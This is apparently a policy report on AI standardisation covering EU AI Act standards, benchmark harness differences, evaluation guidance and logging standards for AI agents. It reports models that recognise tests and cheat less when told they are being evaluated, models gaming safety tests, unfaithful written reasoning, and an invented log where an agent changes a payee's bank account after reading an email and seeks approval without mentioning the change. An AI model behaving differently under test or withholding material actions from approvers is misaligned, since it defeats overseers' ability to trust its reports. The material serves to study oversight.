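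In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they could advise but not vote. But the Commission argued that the 2024 ruling did not extend to drafts, minutes or lists of experts, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, since these would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

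The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration when she decided the case on 25 November 2026. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters in designing any measure that plays a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open and suggested several ways to do so.

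The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. It therefore does not settle whether the committee itself is balanced or open enough. The suggestions do not bind the standards bodies, although the Commission has some influence over them through its requests and funding.

Access also depends partly on money. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses in European standardisation. The consumer organisation has experts in every JTC 21 working group, while the environmental one mostly follows the work from a distance. The Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the length and cost of the process. A faster process might make it easier for them to take part, but the October 2025 measures could make it harder,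 because a small drafting group does more of the work before others see it.

### General-purpose models

These delays did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models. It points developers to a Code of Practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

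The two sets of rules can apply to the same software. If a recruitment company builds a CV-sorting system on another company's general-purpose model, the model's developer already has duties under the Act, while the recruitment company has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. The high-risk standards will help the recruitment company show that its system is accurate and keeps proper logs. The Commission did not ask for these standards to cover whether the underlying model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Even if JTC 21 finishes the standards in all ten areas on time, regulators will lack a harmonised standard for comparing the most capable models.

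## Standards for evaluating advanced AI

There were no harmonised standards for general-purpose models in late 2026, so testers relied mainly on voluntary guidance. Most of that guidance is new. It covers how to run a test and what to record, but not what score would mean a model is too dangerous to release. Agreement on that will probably take much longer.

### Four things to agree on

A standard for evaluating AI could cover any of four things.

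| Subject | Question | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | How should testers run a test and report it? | Every model gets the same tools and the same number of attempts |
| Result format | Which fields must a result contain? | The tester records the model's effort setting in its own field |
| Tester | Who is competent and independent enough? | The developer cannot veto the findings |
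| Threshold | Which results are safe enough? | A model above a set score needs stronger security before release |

Procedures and result formats can mature sooner because people who disagree about risk can still agree on them. For example, they can all record which tools a model had during a test. Two laboratories can also find ambiguous instructions quickly by running the same test and comparing their results, much as developers do for FHIR at connectathons.

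Setting a threshold for evaluation scores requires a procedure that is already settled and evidence that links scores to harm. Such evidence is scarce for disasters that have not happened. The right threshold may also depend on who can use the model, since a score that is acceptable for a model open only to vetted researchers may be unacceptable for one that anyone can download. Even with good evidence, people would disagree about how much risk to accept for the benefits.

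For now, developers mostly set and revise their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that could help develop new biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions can be sensible as knowledge improves, but a company that controls its own thresholds can also move one when a model is about to cross it.

Regulators could set a crude threshold without waiting for full evidence, as legislators do with speed limits. But speed limits work because all speedometers measure the same thing, which AI tests do not yet do.

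### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games made by ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general reasoning. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that it did so only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

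The two setups use different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model, which determines what tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. The article concerns the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, which had a similar gap in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a detailed breakdown of that model's results, including these details of its best run on each harness:

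| Field | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Semi-private set | Semi-private set |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | High |
| What the model keeps between requests | Notes it chose to write | Its hidden reasoning, plus a compressed history |
| Cost of the run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two best scores came from different effort settings as well as different harnesses, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% on one harness and 98.6% on the other, so the harness explains nearly all of the gap between the two best scores.

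On the standard harness, the model's score depended heavily on the effort setting and was 17.5% at low effort. On the adapted harness it was at least 96.7% at every setting, so adding a fixed correction would not convert a score from one harness to the other. Oddly, the model scored 35.2% on the standard harness with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort. This may be partly chance, but the breakdown gives no margins of error.

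Tools also affect results. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and the model built its own programs to read the board and plan routes. ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players it tested had no such help.

The setup can even change which model comes first. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That score puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the table on ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.72%. The table doesn't list the setup, but Fable's 97.72% presumably also comes from an adapted one.

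The score from the standard harness suits comparisons between companies, because all their models are tested the same way. The score from the adapted harness shows what a model can do when people use it as its developer intended, which matters more to a regulator worried about dangerous abilities. But a rule that required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80% on this test would apply to GPT-6.2 Astra under one harness and not the other.

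To explain a gap like this, a report would need the fields in the table above and several more:

- the exact version of the model, the company serving it and whether its safeguards were on
- the versions of the benchmark and the harness code
- the full prompts, the tools available and any other settings
- the number of attempts at each game and how the tester combined them
- the scoring rule, including the human baseline
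- the margin of error
- any sign that the model recognised the test

Readers could use these fields to see why two scores differ, but learning what each model would have scored on the other's setup requires running both models on both setups. ARC Prize has said it will report clearly labelled results from both harnesses in future.

### Guidance from NIST and the network of AI institutes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted NIST AI 800-2, guidance on testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST had apparently not published a final version by early December. A comment from Princeton University objected that the draft concentrates on what models can do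 and urged NIST to give equal attention to whether they do it reliably, which someone deciding whether to trust an AI agent also needs to know.

NIST has also published NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of test results. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which can separate each question's difficulty from each model's ability. NIST applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Readers could use margins of error to judge whether a lead of one or two points is likely to be due to chance.

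The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government AI institutes in nine countries and the EU. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), builds on NIST's draft.

The network distinguishes between scoring a model's answers and obtaining them. Testers should always score answers the same way, but how far they standardise the prompts and settings depends on their purpose. To find out what a model can do at its best, they may need to adjust the prompts for that model, because a badly suited prompt reveals little. ARC Prize faced this choice with its two harnesses.

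Testers who adjust their prompts risk tuning them to the particular questions in the test. The network therefore suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets. Testers explore with a handful, tune their prompts on perhaps 70 to 80% of the questions, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. They should not look at that last set while tuning.

Testers should also keep full logs, including those of any AI model that graded the answers, and record the model's version, provider and settings. The provider matters because companies can serve the same model in ways that change its abilities. Even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, repeated runs can give different answers.

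These recommendations cover most of the fields needed in the ARC-AGI-3 example. But the guidance doesn't prescribe a schema, so testers' records may be as hard to combine as HL7 Version 2 messages.

The guidance is also narrow, covering only automated tests that already exist, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out how to build new tests, how to interpret results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It refers readers elsewhere for advice on designing the harness for agent tests such as ARC-AGI-3. The omitted topics include much of what a regulator wants to know about an advanced model.

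### A joint exercise in ten languages

The network's members also test models together, which is a good way to check whether a procedure works outside the institute that wrote it. In an exercise led by Singapore, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts across five areas, among them privacy, violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model both judged the answers.

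*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the participants' account of the exercise, reports that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI judge varied too. The participants concluded that they needed translations that fit each culture, better-tested instructions for the AI judge and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers.

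The problems found with the method limit what the exercise can show about the models. If a model seems less safe in one language, its safeguards may be weaker in that language, but the translation may also have changed the request, or the judge may have misread the reply. A written procedure could reduce these problems, and the network learned from the exercise what that procedure would have to cover.

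### ISO/IEC documents and researchers' formats

ISO and the IEC started earlier, publishing a technical report on testing AI-based systems in 2020 (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11) and a technical specification on measuring the performance of classifiers in 2022 (ISO/IEC TS 4213). A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email, so a tester can count its mistakes. Mistakes are harder to count when a general-purpose model writes software or works for hours on an open-ended task, because such work has no single correct answer. A newer ISO/IEC series, 42119, covers testing AI systems more broadly.

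Researchers have meanwhile worked on how to describe and store results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) provides a common vocabulary for describing tests, built from terms already in use, but does not tell testers what to do. Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), logs every run in the same structure. In early 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, released a schema called Every Eval Ever to bring together results from different tools.

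The table dates the first two milestones for each piece of work.

| Work | First usable draft | Stable version |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | By March 2026 | Apparently not reached by December 2026 |
| Network guidance | July 2026 | Not reached |
| ISO/IEC testing documents | 2022, for classifiers | None for general-purpose models |
| Researchers' formats | 2024 for Inspect, early 2026 for Every Eval Ever | No clear date |

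The dates for the network and for researchers' formats involve some judgement, because neither the network nor the researchers label their work by these stages. The other three milestones have no dates. No law requires developers to use any of these documents or formats, and no survey shows that most testers do. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that the field is far from comparable use, even for one model on one benchmark.

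The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is the closest thing to a requirement. The network notes that it requires tests to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. That means a test should measure what it is meant to measure, its results should hold outside the test, and others should be able to repeat it. These principles are sound, but two developers could meet them with quite different tests.

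### The tester's access and independence

In many industries, testing laboratories show their competence by being accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for laboratories. AI evaluators could be accredited the same way, but accreditors would need settled test methods to check them against. Rules on evaluators' independence depend less on test methods, so they could come sooner.

A recent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what such rules would need to cover. It examined the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they relied solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's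 comments, none of which affected the conclusions. METR expects the terms of future reviews to be different.

Disclosing the terms helps readers decide how much weight to give a published review, but it does not reveal reviews that a developer has vetoed. A standard could require testers to register each engagement before it starts, so that outsiders would notice if no report appeared.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises giving outside testers only the final version of a model, shortly before release. It argues that the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the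 same access as employees.

Apollo has an interest in this proposal, since it is trying to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. An evaluator who works in the company's offices every day learns more but may also become more reluctant to embarrass it, so a standard for testers would have to protect both access and independence.

### How quickly tests become too easy

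When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, according to the launch paper. The Results table lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November. This rise took less time than the 38 weeks that ISO's voting and comment periods alone require, so a committee that started writing the test into an International Standard on launch day could not have published it before a model scored 100%.

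The test still has some use, because no model in these results has a perfect score on the standard harness and many smaller models score below 10%. But it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, which worry regulators most, when each model uses a harness adapted to it.

The usual reply is that a standard can specify how testers choose questions, run the model and report the score, while a separate body replaces the questions as models improve. Health data standards already work like this, since the maintainers of LOINC can add a code for a new kind of document without anyone rewriting the message that carries it. NIST is taking a similar approach with AITE, a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that handle both images and text.

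I find this reply convincing for result formats and for much of the procedure. A field for the model's version will still be useful in ten years, even if the tests change. The reply is less convincing for scores, because scores on new questions can't be compared directly with earlier results. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. A regulator who had set a threshold on the older test could not apply it to the newer one. Testers can run some models on both versions to link the scales, as examination boards do, but this works poorly when nearly every model scores close to 100% on one test and close to zero on the other.

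New content can also require a new procedure. A multiple-choice test needs rules about prompts and scoring. A game that lasts for hundreds of moves also needs rules about memory, and a test in which an agent runs code needs rules about internet access and containment. ARC Prize added its second harness within months of launching the test. If a committee had standardised the original procedure, it would already have had to consider amending it.

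Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. The tests in a harmonised standard must be reproducible, so the EU would have to give trusted laboratories access to the hidden questions and rely on the laboratories not to leak them.

### Models that recognise tests

Replacing the questions does not help if a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. In one test reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

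The 96% figure is easy to misread, because a model can consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and behave no differently. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If it does so almost as often, the thought is poor evidence that the model is being tested.

Anthropic measured something closer to an effect on behaviour. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored how much each state shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it became better or worse. A regulator cannot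 compare AISI's 96% with Anthropic's 43% because they measure different things, so recognition of tests needs its own standard definition.

Recognizing an evaluation does not always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study published by OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed its results substantially, and a false objective moved them in the opposite direction from the true one.

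A small experiment by an independent researcher fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by mentioning "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The line reveals that the model is in a test, but it also hints at what the test measures, and OpenAI's results suggest that the hint may matter more. peralice calls the findings very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and these figures come from a single environment.

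Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to doing so at nearly the level of US models within a few months. A standards committee could hardly have written a rule about test recognition in those models before the rule became relevant.

The network advises testers to report when a model mentions that it may be in a test and to discuss how this could affect the results. It is sensible to record this, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the network acknowledges that measuring such recognition is an open research problem.

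Standardisation may make it easier for models to recognise that they are being tested. If every laboratory uses the same harness, instructions and style of task, models could learto recognise tests by those features. Developers also often train models on public text that includes descriptions of standard tests. A standard could require testers to vary the setting of a test while keeping the scoring fixed, but this would make results harder to compare. The more direct remedy is to check test results against the model's behaviour in real use, as OpenAI did. That requires records of real use, which usually only the developer and its customers hold.

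## Logging standards for health records and AI systems

Logs are automatic records of what software did and when. Health care has the longest experience of regulating them. US law has required hospitals to record activity in their electronic systems since 2005, but logs from different vendors are still hard to compare. HHS never finished the rules for a 2009 law that widened patients' right to know who received their data. The first common formats for AI logs are still drafts.

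### Access logs in hospitals

An audit log shows who opened or changed a patient's record. An entry might show that a nurse viewed patient 12345's medication list at 14:02 from a computer on ward 6. Hospitals use these logs to catch staff who look up neighbours or celebrities, and lawyers use them to establish when a doctor saw a test result.

HIPAA, the 1996 law behind the claims attachment standard, also required HHS to adopt security standards. HHS published its Security Rule in February 2003, and most organisations had to comply by April 2005. The rule requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic health information. It does not specify which activities or fields to record, although technical formats already existed.

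| Date | Format | What it standardised |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | ASTM E2147 | The contents of access logs and disclosure logs |
| 2004 | RFC 3881 | A message for sending a log entry to another system |
| About 2004 | Audit profile from IHE, a group that writes guides to using health standards | How to collect these messages securely in one place |
| 2014 | FHIR's SecurityEvent, which HL7 renamed AuditEvent in 2015 | The same information as a FHIR resource |

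HL7 based AuditEvent on the earlier messages, so the basic contents (who did what, to which record, when and from where) had changed little since 2004. Even so, AuditEvent was still a trial-use resource in FHIR Release 5 in 2023.

Federal certification filled some of the gaps in the Security Rule. From 2010, certified record systems had to log the date, time, patient, user and action. A 2012 rule adopted the contents of ASTM E2147 and required that the software be unable to change or delete its own log entries. ONC moved to a newer edition of the standard in 2020. But these rules do not require vendors to export logs in a common message format, and vendors can still divide activity into events differently. One product might log the opening of a chart as a single event, while another logs every screen the user visits.

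Melnick, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing physician EHR use with vendor derived data*, tested how well usage data from different vendors could be compared. They could calculate only five of seven proposed measures of how doctors use record systems, such as the total time they spend in them, for 573 physicians at two US health systems with different vendors. Even those five were not strictly equivalent, because each vendor had its own rules for when a user counted as active. The study was about doctors' workload, not security, so logs that are a poor basis for comparing two hospitals can still be good enough to show that a nurse opened a record.

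### The 2009 law on disclosures

Before 2009, patients could ask under HIPAA's privacy rules for an account of disclosures, a list of the times a hospital gave their data to someone outside it. The account left out disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, which include most routine sharing. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, Congress ended this exception for disclosures through an electronic record in the HITECH Act of 2009 and gave patients the right to an account covering the previous three years.

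HHS first asked for views on how to do this. According to Hirsch (2011), a large share of the comments raised concerns about higher costs, disruption to clinical work and the risk of discouraging small practices from adopting electronic records.

HHS nevertheless proposed to go further than Congress had asked. Its proposal, which Foley & Lardner's *HHS Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Disclosure Accounting and Access Reports* dates to 31 May 2011, would have given patients a second right, to an "access report". Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, describes this as a list of everyone who had opened the patient's electronic information, with the date and time. The list would have included the hospital's own staff, whatever their purpose, and covered more systems than the main health record. HHS had noticed that some organisations received few requests for the existing accounts, and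 JD Supra suggests HHS concluded that patients did not care about the information.

HHS thought the burden would be reasonable because the Security Rule already required logs of such access, according to Mondaq's *HHS-OCR Issues Proposed Rule On HIPAA Privacy Rule Accounting Requirements*. Bloomberg Law's *The HIPAA Accounting NPRM and the Future of Health Care Privacy* called this an unreasonable interpretation of the Security Rule and the whole proposal "fundamentally misguided". The Security Rule's wording supports the first criticism, because a hospital could comply by keeping separate logs in its laboratory, pharmacy and billing systems, each in its own format, with no way to combine them into a report that a patient could read.

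Many of the critics were lawyers whose clients would have had to produce the reports, so the judgment of HHS's own advisers carries more weight. A federal advisory group called the Tiger Team studied the proposal for months and held a day-long hearing in September 2013. That December, it concluded that the access report was overbroad, lacked value, and did not balance patients' interests against the administrative burden as HITECH required (Mondaq's *ONC Tiger Team Takes a Bite Out of the Proposed Access Report*).

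According to the federal regulatory agenda of May 2018, HHS planned to withdraw the proposal. HHS asked the public for ideas again that December but has apparently issued no final rule since. Seventeen years after HITECH, hospitals keep detailed logs and certified systems record a standard set of details, but the government has not decided how much of this information patients may see.

### What an AI agent's log could hold

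An AI agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email search or a payment system, and using the results to choose its next step. After an accident, an investigator can interview a nurse but can learn little by asking an agent, which may have no memory of the task and may be running on a different model by then. An agent's log therefore has to hold more than a hospital's:

- **Model version:** the exact release, because a name such as "latest" can refer to a different model a week later
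- **Instructions:** the user's request and any standing instructions from the company that built the agent
- **Tool calls:** each tool the agent used, what it sent and what came back
- **Outputs:** the text, files or code that the agent produced
- **Human approvals:** who approved an action, and what they saw when they did
- **Time stamps:** times from synchronised clocks, so that investigators can line up logs from several companies
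- **Identity:** the user, the agent and the account whose permissions it used

The invented log below covers one task. An employee named Ortiz asks an agent to pay an invoice from Harlow, a supplier. A week later, the real Harlow complains that it has not received the money.

```
01 09:00:02 request   user=ortiz text="Pay invoice 4410"
02 09:00:03 start     agent=paybot-3.2 model=m7-2026-09-14 account=finance-shared
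03 09:00:05 tool      read_invoice id=4410 result="Harlow, EUR 18,400"
04 09:00:09 tool      search_email query="Harlow bank details" result="2 found"
05 09:00:14 tool      read_email id=8812 result=ok hash=9f3c...
06 09:00:21 tool      update_supplier name=Harlow bank_account=...7731 result=ok
07 09:00:24 ask       to=ortiz text="Pay Harlow EUR 18,400?"
08 09:03:50 approval  user=ortiz decision=yes
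09 09:03:52 tool      send_payment to=Harlow amount="EUR 18,400" result=ok
10 09:03:55 output    text="Invoice 4410 has been paid."
```

The investigator can tell from these ten lines that the agent read an email, changed the supplier's bank account seven seconds later, and then asked for approval without mentioning the change.

| Question | Answer from the log |
|---|---|
| Which model was running? | The release of 14 September 2026 (line 2) |
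| What changed the bank account? | The agent (line 6) |
| Who approved the payment? | Ortiz, or someone using Ortiz's login (line 8) |
| Did the approval request mention the new account? | No (line 7) |
| What did the email say? | Unknown. The hash, a short code calculated from the text, can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot recreate it |
| Why did the agent trust the email? | Unknown |
| What were the agent's standing instructions? | Unknown, unless the company archived them for version 3.2 |
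| Did other programs use the same account that morning? | Unknown, because the account is shared |
| Where did the money go next? | Unknown. The bank has that record, under a different reference number |
| Has anyone altered the log? | Unknown |

Line 7 is probably the most important entry. If the log recorded only that a person had approved the payment, Ortiz would seem at fault. The wording of the request shows that Ortiz could not have known about the new account.

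Keeping the full text of the email would help even more. The investigator could see whether it contained a forged notice or a hidden instruction to the agent, and could replay the task on the same model. But the company would also have to store the full text of every email its agents read, including any personal information.

### The AI Act's logging duties and ISO/IEC 24970

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help identify risks and monitor the system once it is in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

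The company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Under the postponed schedule, these duties start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to investigate problems that people notice late. In the visa case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, a model had filed the first applications in May. The Act's high-risk duties did not cover that test, but a company that deleted its logs after six months and discovered such a problem in December would have lost the earliest evidence.

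Two standards will fill in the detail, ISO/IEC 24970, which is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general, and prEN 18229-1, which is a European one. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European standard relates it to the Act, so that companies that follow the European standard can benefit from a presumption of conformity. This avoids writing the same rules twice, but a delay to one standard can hold up the other.

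ISO and the IEC registered the international project on 15 March 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 24970*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) lists the vote on the enquiry draft as running from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. The text had reached the final-draft stage by early June, but ISO (2026) did not list it among July's published standards or final-draft votes. The German standards body DIN still listed it as a final draft in mid-November. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned date of the European edition, 39 months after registration.

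The European standard is at an earlier stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that the draft was due to go to public enquiry in February 2025 but did not go until 28 May 2026. The same entry lists publication for 30 May 2027, which would leave six months before the duties begin. If the draft moves as fast as the quality management standard EN 18286 did, it could be published around the end of February 2027.

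It is not yet clear how comparable ISO/IEC 24970 will make logs. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common capabilities, requirements and a "supporting information model", which would set out the things a log describes and how they relate. DIN's more recent summary mentions the capabilities and requirements but not the model. The responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), approved changes to the scope in October 2024, so it may have dropped the model, or DIN's summary may just be shorter. Without a model, two companies could meet the standard and still produce records that an investigator has to translate by hand.

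### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Software engineers have been developing a more detailed format through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records they use to find faults and measure performance. Its basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Each span can point to the operation that caused it, so an engineer can follow a task from the user's request to the last tool call.

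OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which date from 2024, give the fields common names. For example, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the record of a model call by combining the type of operation with the name of the requested model. There are separate conventions for agents and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools.

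OpenTelemetry's AI conventions have changed often. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in five successive releases. One release replaced the field `gen_ai.system`, which identified the model's supplier, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Later releases added details of tool calls, reasoning tokens and multi-agent workflows. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository so that they could develop on a separate schedule. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that by 21 August the new repository had no official release and its contents still had "Development" status.

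To protect existing users from these changes, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* recommends that tools already using version 1.36 or earlier keep producing records in the old format by default. Users can opt in to the latest version. This avoids breaking a company's monitoring, but two programs can then both follow OpenTelemetry and use different names for the same field. Version 2 of HL7's messaging standard has a similar problem with old connections.

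By default, the conventions also leave out much of what an investigator would want. Prompts, replies and the data passed to tools are optional fields because they may be sensitive or very large. The default log of the Harlow payment would show that the agent had used the `update_supplier` tool, but not the new account number. Engineers can often diagnose a slow system without this information, but a fraud investigator needs it.

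### US work on agents

US agencies have concentrated on AI agents' identity and permissions. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do. This matters for logging because, even in a common format, logs cannot show which agent made a payment if several share an account.

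*Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, guidance on a US government website, says comprehensive audit logs are "typically recommended" so that hospitals can tie requests to particular users, agents and organisations. It adds that methods for identifying agents and delegating authority to them are still evolving. Health Data Management's *HL7 brings standardization prowess to aid wider use of trustworthy AI* describes an HL7 project on a smaller part of the problem, how FHIR records should mark conclusions drawn by AI. This would help a doctor see that software had suggested a diagnosis.

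The table compares the health and AI standards. It leaves out the US work on agents, which had not produced a logging standard.

| Milestone | US health access logs | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | August 1996, HIPAA | March 2024 | May 2023, Commission's request | 2024 |
| First usable draft | 2001, for the contents | November 2025 | May 2026 | 2024 |
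| Stable version | 2004, for the message | Planned for June 2027 | Planned for May 2027 | No date |
| Legal requirement | April 2005 to keep logs; about 2014 for standard contents | None | None, but it will support duties from December 2027 | None |
| Majority use | By 2013 in subsidised hospitals, for keeping some kind of log | Not reached | Not reached | No reliable figures |
| Comparable use | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

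The 2013 date comes from a survey by HHS's Office of Inspector General, which found that nearly all hospitals receiving federal subsidies for electronic records had audit functions. Counting the ISO/IEC and European enquiry drafts as usable is generous, because companies had little reason to build on texts that could still change.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

A hospital log records that someone opened a patient's file, but an AI agent's full log may contain the file itself and everything the user typed. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and a large store of such logs would also attract thieves. A company could keep a record of the tools, times and approvals for each task for a long time, and store the full text separately for a shorter period under stricter controls. However, nobody knows in advance which texts an investigator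 will need.

Storage may cost less than companies fear. Suppose a large company's agents complete a million tasks a day and the full text of each takes up 20 megabytes. Six months of logs would take up about 3,600 terabytes. At two US cents per gigabyte a month, roughly what cloud companies charge, storing them would cost about $73,000 a month. Running the agents would cost far more, about $3 million a month even at ten cents a task. Protecting the logs, searching them and removing personal information before outsiders read them would probably cost more than storage.

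Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because an investigator and a competitor may want the same information. A company's standing instructions to its agent can take months to develop. Developers of leading models often hide the full text of a model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it, so a business that rents such a model cannot log it. A rule that required "complete" logs would have to specify which company keeps each part.

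### Tampering

A company that faces a fine or a lawsuit has a motive to edit its logs. In the 2013 survey, 44% of hospitals reported that they could delete their audit logs. This doesn't mean that any did, but outsiders had to trust them not to.

One remedy is for each entry to include a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 6, the hash stored in entry 7 no longer matches. Whoever controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash after the change. To guard against this, the company can regularly send the latest hash to an outside body, which can later check that the earlier entries have not changed. The outside body learns nothing about their contents, so privacy and trade secrets are protected.

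This method detects changes to entries but not events that the software never recorded. If an agent reaches the payment system by a route that bypasses the logger, the log will omit what it did there. An investigator can find such gaps by comparing the log with independent records, such as the bank's. Companies also have to prevent agents from writing to their own logs, since an agent with broad permissions might delete entries by accident or to hide a failure.

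### Whether a model's reasoning is a reliable record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced them. In the Harlow case, the written reasoning might include a sentence such as "the supplier has changed banks", which would suggest that the email deceived the agent, even if something else influenced it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The hints were also artificial, and a model may be less able to omit a step when it needs written reasoning to do a difficult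 task.

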